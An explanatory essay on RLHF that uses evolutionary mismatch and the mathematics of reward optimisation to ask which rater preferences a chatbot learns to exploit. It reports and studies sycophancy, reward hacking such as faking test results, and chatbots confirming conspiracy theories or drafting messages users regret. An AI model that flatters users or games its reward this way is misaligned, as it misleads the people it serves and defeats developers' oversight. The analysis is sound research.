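# Predicting which human feedback preferences are most exploitable from evolutionary mismatch

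## How human ratings shape a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers use it because a person can often recognise a clear or tactful answer more easily than a programmer can specify one. The model learns to satisfy whatever preferences influence the ratings, including ones the raters would reject on reflection. Biologists have long studied animals whose preferences lead them to make harmful choices, sometimes because their surroundings have changed and sometimes because another animal benefits from the mistake. Their work may help predict which human preferences a chatbot will learn to exploit.

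Suppose a user tells a chatbot that antibiotics always clear up her colds, and asks which one to request from her doctor. The chatbot drafts two answers. One explains that viruses cause colds, that antibiotics do not act on viruses, and that she would probably have recovered within about a week anyway. The other praises her for knowing her own body and names a drug. A rater, working quickly and perhaps sharing the user's belief, picks the second. This example is invented, but in experiments raters have sometimes rewarded agreement over accuracy.

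### From predicted text to rated answers

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares this model to "a sophisticated autocomplete feature" in its notice on model training. Given the question about antibiotics, a base model might well continue with three more questions in the style of a health forum. It learns to answer instead through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates examples of good answers written by people.

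Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a procedure in which each judgment is recorded as the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, without the rater's reason. In the antibiotics case, no one could tell from the record whether the rater liked the compliment, the name of the drug or the shorter text.

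No developer could afford a human verdict on every answer that a model produces in training, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the verdicts. Developers commonly build it, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) explains, from the fine-tuned chatbot itself, with an added layer that outputs a single number for each answer. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024) gives it in the first of these two equivalent forms:

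$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The left side is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and *r* is the reward of each answer. The second form is a logistic function of the difference in reward. If the answer that agrees about antibiotics has a reward of 1.2 and the one that corrects has 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and the chance that a rater prefers agreement is about 62 per cent. Adding ten to both rewards would not change that chance. A reward therefore measures how a particular set of raters judges an answer relative to the alternatives, and no reward value means that an answer is true.

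Training reverses this calculation by adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If 62 of every 100 raters choose the agreeing response, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 0.5, regardless of what the other 38 knew about viruses. The formula assumes one underlying reward for all raters, so an informed minority's choices count only as variation around the shared score.

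In the last step the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. In the version that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, the quantity to maximise for an answer *A* amounts to

$$r(A) - \beta \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(A)}{p_{\text{old}}(A)}$$

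where $p_{\text{new}}(A)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, $p_{\text{old}}(A)$ is the probability under the fine-tuned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Without this term the model's text loses coherence, according to *Back to Basics* (2024), and *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* presents it as a guard against exploiting errors in the reward model.

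If β is 0.1 and the agreeing answer has become four times as probable as it was after fine-tuning, the penalty on it is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 4, or about 0.14. That is much less than its 0.5 lead in reward. The penalty also depends only on distance from the earlier model, so it restrains a drift towards accuracy as much as one towards flattery. Mathematical work has since established conditions under which optimisation enlarges a small bias of this kind.

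### Whose approval counts

Raters judge answers from different positions. Many are paid annotators. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report released with the models in September 2026, Anthropic says it engages crowd workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. An annotator often judges an answer to somebody else's question, so if the answer compliments the user's poem, the annotator is reading praise for a stranger. Annotators usually have instructions to follow, and the advice they approve rarely affects them.

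Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are rating answers to their own questions, so any compliment in an answer is addressed to them. In April 2025 OpenAI added these clicks as an extra reward signal in a ChatGPT update that it soon withdrew because the chatbot had become sycophantic. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI also said it tests candidate models on a small number of users and compares their clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users' approval can therefore affect both how a company trains a model and which model it releases.

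Public comparison sites such as Arena draw a third group of raters. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The answers are addressed to the voter, who is often just testing the models and has no real use for what they say. The votes are mainly used to rank models, and Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* cites Arena as a form of human evaluation. If a laboratory chose between versions of a model by their rank on such a site, it would be selecting for the voters' tastes even if it never trained on their votes.

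A cue is any feature of an answer that raters respond to, such as praise, agreement or length. Who receives the answer should matter more for some cues than for others. Praise should work better on the person it praises than on an annotator reading that person's conversation, while a confident tone or a neat layout could impress either. This is an inference from the three situations and needs testing.

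### Human ratings in 2026

Human raters no longer supply the whole training signal. Another language model can compare answers in their place, a practice called AI feedback. Developers can also write down the conduct they want. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document called a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result by verifying a proof or running the code, then reward the model without a rater.

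The laboratories' own documents nevertheless show that people still take part in training. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and says it may train on chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons. The summary does not specify whether the click itself counts as a reward. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes human trainers who review Claude's responses during training, alongside the constitution.

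Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists "human-preference data" as part of the later stage of training, along with reinforcement learning data and examples of how to follow instructions. Google's earlier *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes more specifically how such data is used. Human preference data shapes the model's general conduct, while reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data strengthens its reasoning.

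OpenAI's use of human ratings is less clear. An undated OpenAI explainer calls RLHF "industry standard" and describes people who write sample answers and rate the model's answers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with ChatGPT, synthetic data from the company's earlier models, and material that vendors and experienced professionals created, but does not mention ratings separately. Some of that material could well include ratings.

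In these summaries, none of the three companies states what share of the training signal comes from people. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave Google no credit for stating how it acquires its data, a category that includes human annotation. The current weight of human ratings is therefore unknown. It is probably greatest in personal advice, conversation and tone, where no automatic check exists and a pleasing answer is hardest to tell from a good one. AI feedback does not necessarily remove human preferences from the process, because a judge model trained with RLHF may carry its raters' preferences into its verdicts.

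### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, as in the answer that names an antibiotic. Reward hacking is the wider engineering problem of earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, as when a model that should write working code detects the test and prints the expected result. The two overlap only in part. Faking a test result involves no flattery, and a chatbot may flatter users because its base model learned from flattering text, before anyone rated its answers. Sycophancy is a case of reward hacking when developers use ratings to measure the quality of answers and the model raises its ratings by pleasing people instead of improving its answers.

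Sycophancy is harder to measure than to define. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) sorted the methods in use into five approaches. Some researchers invent a persona for the user, such as a doctoral student at MIT, and check whether the answers change to suit it. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and count the reversals. Others put misleading words in a question, pair an image with a false description of it, or have a second language model judge the answers. In the studies reviewed, no researchers measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic answers. Researchers in one study used crowdworkers, but asked them about the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend a narrower label, such as "agreeableness bias", when researchers have not measured human perception.

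In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in May 2026, Anthropic reported on conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude. The company still relied on an automatic classifier to judge sycophancy, but it defined the term carefully. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of the conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

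The complaint has limited force for factual questions, because changing a right answer to a wrong one is a failure whether or not the user feels flattered. It is stronger for praise and comfort, where the person receiving the answer may be the best judge of whether it was fawning or kind. A claim about raters' preferences also needs evidence about raters, which a count of how often a chatbot gives way under pressure cannot provide.

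### Evolution as a source of predictions

Which preferences will a model trained on ratings exploit most, and can we use evolutionary biology to identify them in advance? A preference is exploitable if a model can supply the preferred cue without the benefit it once indicated, and doing so goes against the rater's reflective interest. That interest is what the person would want if they were informed, unhurried and aware of the answer's later effects. For example, praise from a demanding teacher is evidence of good work, but a chatbot can give the same praise to any work.

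Research on evolutionary mismatch and sexual conflict seems relevant. Evolutionary mismatch occurs when traits that helped organisms in past environments harm them in a new one. Sexual conflict is a difference between the evolutionary interests of males and females, and it can favour both manipulation and resistance to it. No established research programme connects either field to RLHF, so predictions of this kind are inferences, and whether they hold depends on findings about actual raters and models.

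The nearest technical precedent is a short paper by Mattsson (2025), *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, which treats RLHF as a game between two populations of models. Each model can give aligned answers, which fit human values and the prompt's intention, or misaligned ones. If only one of two answers is aligned, the judge picks it, with a small rate of error. Otherwise, the judge's bias towards one model decides. Strategies spread by replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary theory that makes a strategy more common when it does better than the population's average. Both populations settle on alignment if the judge is fairly even-handed, but Mattsson concludes that under a strongly biased judge, the less favoured model becomes misaligned while its rival stays aligned.

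If the judge errs 10 per cent of the time and the first model wins only 5 per cent of contests between two aligned answers, that model does better with misaligned answers, which beat aligned ones by error 10 per cent of the time. This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because Mattsson's stated condition requires an equally strong bias between two misaligned answers. On the paper's own payoffs, the favoured model would then also do better with misaligned answers, winning 95 per cent of contests instead of the 90 per cent it would win by staying aligned, so no fixed pair of strategies is stable.

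The larger limitation of Mattsson's model is that its judge favours a particular AI model, whereas human raters favour particular features of answers. Mattsson does note that if both answers to a mathematical question are correct, a preference between them cannot reinforce correctness and will reinforce something else, such as brevity or an authoritative voice. But the paper does not analyse which features raters favour or why.

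The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has drawn a broader analogy between aligning AI systems with people and the way natural selection has aligned animals' brains with their genes. Selection gives brains circuits that treat cues of food, danger or a suitable mate as rewarding or punishing. Miller stresses that working circuits evolved only after many failures, and notes that other animals exploit the imperfect ones. Some males, for example, court females with fake gifts of food, and females can evolve scepticism in response. But in his analogy humanity corresponds to the genes, as the slower party trying to direct a more capable one. Neither he nor Mattsson compares the rater to the courted female, as a receiver whose responses another party can trigger.

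## What raters prefer and what they would endorse on reflection

Calling a rater's preference exploitable implies that the rater loses something when a chatbot satisfies it. Evolutionary history alone cannot establish that loss. The claim involves three separate things: what raised reproductive success in the past, what a person prefers when rating, and what that person would endorse on reflection.

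On the usual account, a taste for sweetness helped our ancestors find energy when it was scarce. Someone who reaches for a third doughnut is following a preference that once served reproduction, but on reflection she may wish she had stopped at one. Sexual desire evolved because sex produced children, but a couple using contraception want sex without conception, both in the moment and on reflection, even though this works against reproductive success.

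Suppose a man about to put his savings into a café asks a chatbot to assess his business plan, and it calls the plan brilliant. He enjoys the answer and clicks thumbs up. But the rent would exceed any plausible revenue, and had he known this, he would have wanted the chatbot to tell him so instead. For his ancestors, praise may have been a sign of good work, of an ally, or of both. We don't need to know which to see that he would reject the answer once informed.

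That informed, unhurried verdict expresses his reflective interest. That interest depends on his own aims, so two people can have opposite reflective interests in the same answer. The verdict is hypothetical, which makes it hard to measure.

### Conflicts within one person

Much of the vocabulary for such conflicts comes from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The paper distinguishes a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, from a second-order desire, which is a desire to have a desire. For example, a doctor might want to feel an addict's craving to understand her patients, without wanting to take the drug. If she also wanted the craving to move her to act, she would have what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

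Frankfurt illustrated the idea with drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving, while a willing addict is glad to have it. A third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. A user who rewards flattery could be in any of these positions, and we couldn't tell which from the click.

Reflective interest is broader than second-order volition because it includes wishes a person would form only if he knew more. The café owner does not wish to be free of his desire for praise, because he does not know that this praise is empty. Second-order volition also raises a regress, since a third-order desire could overrule a second-order one, and so on. As the philosopher Greenspan reads him, Frankfurt stops the regress with wholeheartedness, a clear higher-order commitment that actually leads to action. Some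 people have no such commitment, so a user who is torn about whether she ought to want reassurance may have no settled reflective interest for a researcher to discover.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned a similar conflict into mathematics. They begin with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away. Their model concerns online platforms, and it gives each user an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each post or video, the impulsive self continues automatically with probability *p*. The forward-looking self still wants more with probability *q*. If *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self and *W* is the value of spending the time elsewhere, then a user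 who visits the platform can expect

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the time when the forward-looking self is content to stay, and the second covers the overrun, when only impulse keeps the session going.

If *W* is 1, *v* is 2 and *q* is 0.75, a user with no impulsive viewing sees four items on average and gains 4 units of benefit. If the platform finds content that raises *p* to 0.8, the user sees eight items and gains nothing. Raising *q* to 0.875 and leaving *p* at zero would also lead the user to see eight items, but with a benefit of 8. The platform cannot distinguish the two cases by session length alone. If it keeps raising *p* to lengthen sessions, it ends where the benefit reaches zero, because any further increase makes the user quit altogether.

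Kleinberg and colleagues allow that impulsive appeal is not always bad, since content can be both more compelling and more valuable, just as a host can safely refill a bowl of salad. They also assume, without trying to prove it, that the forward-looking self holds the person's actual preferences. Applying their model to ratings takes a further inference. A developer who sees only ratings has much the same problem as the platform in the model, because a higher score could come from a better answer or a more pleasing one. But a rating is at least a judgment, and it probably reflects the forward-looking self more than reaching for another chip does.

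Psychologists draw a different distinction, between wanting a thing and liking it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence for their theory that the brain chemical dopamine drives the pursuit of rewards but not the pleasure of consuming them. In the early experiments, researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions of rats. The rats never ate voluntarily, but when a sweet solution entered their mouths, they licked their lips and showed other normal facial signs of enjoyment. Other researchers let cocaine users press one button for saline and another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users reported that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the one for cocaine more often. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people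 more reactive to drug cues, so wanting grows while liking stays level or falls.

Not everyone accepts the distinction. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Edmund Rolls's theory, in which the same specification of a reward explains both why an animal works for it and what the animal feels on getting it. This account is simpler, since genes need to specify each goal only once. Even those who separate the two expect them to usually go together, and *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* presents addiction as the most prominent exception.

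For chatbots, the distinction between liking and wanting is useful mainly as a warning about how to interpret data. A rating given straight after an answer probably reflects liking, while frequent return visits may reflect wanting. A four-week trial has since measured the two separately in chatbot users. Neither amounts to endorsement, since a smoker can want and enjoy each cigarette and still sincerely wish to stop.

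### Measuring reflective interest

Researchers can't directly observe what a rater would prefer if fully informed and unhurried, so they use substitutes. The most direct is to give people the missing information and ask them again. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with 200 participants in a simulated shop. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questioned a chatbot that had access to product details hidden from the participant. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought the item learned whether it met the requirement and could return it. All participants then rated the chatbot again.

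Half the participants used a model trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback given after seeing a simulated outcome.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first impressions barely distinguished a misleading chatbot from a fairly honest one. The study does not show that human ratings produced the misleading chatbot, because a language model replaced the human raters during training. The conditions were also favourable, because Liang and colleagues assigned the buyer's requirement themselves and a single checkable fact settled whether the purchase was a good one. A conversation about grief has no such fact, and whoever decides which information to reveal could influence people's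 second judgment.

A researcher can instead ask for a delayed rating. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. They concede that replies may be sparse and biased, and that collecting them could intrude on privacy. A deeper problem is that the conversation may have changed the person giving the later rating. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI for future such conversations, a significantly higher share than among those who talked to a person. These participants had found the AI more supportive than they expected, so their choice might reflect learning rather than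 distortion, and a delayed rating cannot show which.

Regret seems to avoid this problem because it is the person's own judgment against an earlier choice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for regret in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In about fifty instances, users had sent messages that the chatbot drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many soon regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me". In about fifty others, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the chatbot confirmed, and had sometimes ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still expressed belief in the theories and no regret. So people are least likely to express regret when the deception has worked best. The researchers could also detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. And people sometimes regret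 a sound decision that turned out badly, so counting their regret would unfairly penalize good advice.

The remaining approach is to measure what happens in the person's life, such as whether a student learned the material or a couple repaired their relationship, instead of asking for opinions of the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which people who talked with a sycophantic chatbot reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. Measuring such outcomes can reveal a harm that users never connect with the chatbot. But somebody has to choose which outcome to measure. Reconciliation is a poor measure for a person who ought to leave the relationship, and a test score is irrelevant for someone who only wanted a form filled in. Life outcomes also have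 many causes, so it is hard to trace one back to a particular answer, which Anderson and colleagues call a credit-assignment problem.

The measures fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a strong result on one. In the shopping study, the same model did best on the informed rating, the returns and the objective quality of the purchase. The measures are likely to conflict more often for comfort and companionship.

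### From an evolved preference to a mistaken one

With these distinctions in place, we can examine the inference from evolution to exploitation. In its simplest form it runs:

1. People evolved a preference for a cue because the cue once came with a benefit.
2. A chatbot supplies the cue without that benefit.
3. Therefore the preference misleads people when they use a chatbot.

A preference can stop producing the result it evolved for without misleading the person who has it. Sexual desire evolved because sex led to children. Contraception prevents that result, but a couple who do not want a child lose nothing they value by using it. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, but people are not obliged to make that their goal.

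The missing premise is that, on reflection, the person values something more than the cue itself, either the benefit the cue once indicated or something else they will lose by following it. The café owner meets this condition because he wants a business that survives. A woman who reads the eulogy she has written to a chatbot the night before the funeral may not meet it. The chatbot's praise may tell her little about the quality of the writing, but she was hoping for a kind word to steady her.

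Once we add this premise, we no longer need the first one to show that anyone has been misled. Empty praise harms the café owner whether his taste for it is evolved or learned. Evolutionary history may still help us predict, before anyone has collected ratings, which cues people will respond to strongly and which of those responses will persist after the benefit has gone. But we need evidence about a particular person's aims to determine whether satisfying one of those responses harms that person.

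### Whether reflection escapes the same doubt

Some philosophers draw a more radical conclusion from evolution, that some or all of our values are unjustified. Their evolutionary debunking arguments rest on two premises, that natural selection shaped these values and that it does not track the truth about what is valuable. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the reasoning with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. If you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief, the belief might still be true, but you no longer have grounds for holding it.

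Dale and Saad argue that anyone who wants to align AI with human values must address debunking arguments, even though the standing of these arguments is extremely controversial. One reason is that developers might aim at people's reflective interests, meaning the preferences people would have with full information. That information includes the evolutionary origins of their preferences, and some people would revise their values if they learned about these origins. Dale and Saad doubt that RLHF on everyday behaviour would prepare a model for this, because ordinary adults without special training are a poor guide to how one should respond to a debunking argument.

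One objection to using evolution to discredit a taste for flattery is that the same argument would also discredit the judgments people make on reflection. The capacity to reflect evolved too, and so did many of the concerns people consult when they reflect, such as care for their children or their standing among friends. Dale and Saad describe an ambitious version of the debunking argument, in which any judgment about how to correct our values is as suspect as the values themselves.

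The reply works against a crude argument that treats evolved preferences as errors because they evolved, but it is weaker against the argument with the added premise. The café owner's wish for a solvent business is not a judgment about some truth beyond his own aims, so its causes cannot show that it is mistaken. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette. Our attitudes determine what counts as polite, so it would be odd to debunk the rules of politeness by explaining where those attitudes came from. They caution that such explanations may themselves change a person's attitudes. Someone might stop caring about status on learning why people care about it. Her reflective interest would then have changed, and a researcher would have to ask her to find this out.

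Reflection also depends on factual beliefs, and whether these can be checked matters more than the evolutionary origins of the faculties that produce them. The café owner can compare the chatbot's praise with a month of takings. His ability to do arithmetic evolved, as his love of praise did, but he can use a bank statement to catch his mistakes. The reply still largely holds where no such check exists. A person can spend weeks thinking over a theory with a chatbot that supplies both reasons and encouragement. The users who went on believing in conspiracies had, in a sense, reflected. Reflective interest therefore has to be informed as well as unhurried, and "informed" has to include information from outside the conversation.

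### The charge of paternalism

A critic may object that appealing to reflective interest lets researchers overrule raters by claiming to know what they really wanted. This objection applies to all the measures above, since someone other than the user chooses the facts to reveal, the delay or the outcome. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs up at above-average rates, but allowed that this could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. They note that deference is not harmful in itself, and that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, even if its intentions are good.

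The best answer is that reflective interest can count in favour of comfort as well as against it. A person can know that a chatbot's sympathy requires no sacrifice from it, think this over, and still want the sympathy. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, she endorses her own desire, though she need not be addicted. Praise and warmth are therefore not errors in themselves. Someone ashamed of needing reassurance may even have a second-order desire to do without it that she would drop on further thought. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* also provides some experimental evidence for the objection, since, as its title reports, the advantage of AI support depended on people having chosen it.

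What people choose does not always show what they would endorse on reflection. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among styles of response, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. Wanting to feel understood is a good reason. But in the same research, people became less satisfied with their human contacts over three weeks of conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. To learn whether users would endorse their choice on reflection, researchers would have to tell them about this effect and let them choose again. Some would probably still choose the sycophantic chatbot, and by the definition used here, it would not be exploiting them.

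Users often don't have to choose between kindness and candour. Anderson and colleagues distinguish emotional support from endorsement of the user's beliefs or plans. A chatbot can acknowledge how much the café means to its owner and still tell him that the rent is too high.

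## How training enlarges a small bias in ratings

In the antibiotics example, 62 per cent of raters preferred the answer that agreed with the user. A chatbot trained on their ratings can end up agreeing with users far more often than that, because training favours the higher-scoring answer every time and nothing in the procedure keeps the chatbot's answers in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. The mathematics comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which proves when training makes a model more sycophantic and tests the prediction on public reward models.

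### How reward reshapes the answers

Developers maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. This problem has an exact solution. If we write *s* for 1/β, so that a weak penalty means a large *s*, the ideal trained model gives answer *A* with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(A) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(A)\, e^{s\,r(A)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the average of $e^{s\,r}$ over the fine-tuned model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number *s* measures optimisation pressure. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for *s* itself.) Ideal training of this kind adds no new answers. It multiplies the probability of each answer the model could already give by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

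Suppose the fine-tuned model agrees with false claims 30 per cent of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction, which is the gap that a 62 per cent preference produces. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.5s}$. At strength 2 that factor is 2.72, and the model agrees 54 per cent of the time. At strength 4 the factor is 7.39, and it agrees 76 per cent of the time. The raters' preference is still 62 per cent throughout. The same calculation for other starting points gives these shares of agreeing answers:

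| Agreement before training | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 | *s* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

A model that starts out agreeing half the time matches the raters' 62 per cent at strength 1 and exceeds it at any higher strength. The penalty of 0.1 in the earlier example corresponds to strength 10. Real training approximates the ideal solution, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how any particular chatbot will behave.

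Real answers also have many different rewards, not just two. The first theorem in the paper covers the general case. Let *g* be any feature of an answer, such as whether it agrees with a false claim. Training changes the average of *g* by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\; e^{s\,r})}{Z}$$

where the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, is taken over the fine-tuned model's answers. The feature becomes more common exactly when answers that have it tend to have a higher value of $e^{s\,r}$. For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share *a* of the answers, the change equals

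$$\frac{a(1-a)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{s\,r}$ among the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average among the rest. In the worked example at strength 2, we can set the reward of a correction to zero, because only differences matter. Then $m_1$ is 2.72, $m_0$ is 1 and *Z* is 1.52, and the change is 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 24 percentage points.

When optimisation is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections. In this account, a model shifts gradually towards agreement as optimisation pressure increases. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account, in which sycophancy is a stable equilibrium for a learner that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy, and safe behaviour breaks down abruptly.

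### Where the reward gap comes from

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can give one kind of answer a higher reward than the other. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average the results. A 62 per cent preference gives ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the choices don't fit, the two can even have opposite signs, as in a case they construct with four possible answers, where the raters' bias towards agreement is 0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07.

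A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive gap either. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly flattering and beat corrections 62 per cent of the time, while the rest are grovelling and win once in 200 comparisons. Raters then prefer agreement 56 per cent of the time overall, but the grovelling answers' very low rewards pull the mean reward of agreeing answers about 0.09 below that of corrections. Very weak training would make the model slightly less agreeable. At strength 2, however, training almost eliminates the grovelling answers and makes the mild ones more common, so raters who reliably reject grovelling can still raise a model's agreement from 30 to 51 per cent.

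Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find an agreeing answer kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's false belief. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own questions, so the researchers conjecture, without testing it, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent annotators.

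In real data, raters prefer the answer that agrees more with the user somewhat less than 62 per cent of the time. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices. Among pairs whose answers differed in agreement, raters chose the one that agreed more about 59 per cent of the time in both Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and votes from Chatbot Arena, and 52.5 per cent of the time in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. In the worked example at strength 2, a 59 per cent preference would raise agreement from 30 to 47 per cent, and a 52.5 per cent preference would raise it to 34 per cent.

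Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was often right. The datasets differed most where the user was wrong. When users made false claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points more often in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take these results as evidence against the idea that annotators generally prefer agreement. They also point out that if the users in a dataset are mostly right, raters could favor agreement for good reasons and their ratings could still teach a model to associate agreement itself with reward.

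### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also apply optimisation pressure without further training. In best-of-*N* selection, the model writes *N* answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this multiplies the probability of each answer by

$$N\,U^{N-1}$$

where *U* is the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than this one. With 16 answers to choose from, the top-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely and an answer in the middle of the range becomes about 2,000 times less likely. A feature becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with $U^{N-1}$, much as in the first theorem.

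The selection depends only on the order of the rewards, so a very slight bias has the same effect as a large one if it is consistent. In the worked example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the user sees a correction only if all *N* answers are corrections. With four answers, the chance that the user sees an agreeing answer is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, and it would still be 76 per cent if the reward gap were 0.05 instead of 0.5. With real reward models, the scores of the two groups overlap, which weakens the effect.

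### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake, using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

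Agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and slightly more often when the user had challenged the model. The share was similar for all three reward models, including the larger ones.

The researchers then applied best-of-*N* selection to answers from a different model. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often where the reward favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. According to the theory, the mean gap determines the direction of the drift only when optimisation is weak. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers count for more and can reverse the direction, as the mild flattery did in the example above. In the best-of-*N* experiment, however, the mean gap still predicted the direction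 as *N* grew.

Part of the measured gap may reflect style. An instruction to support the user can make answers more assertive or encouraging as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, but agreeing would not clearly be a mistake.

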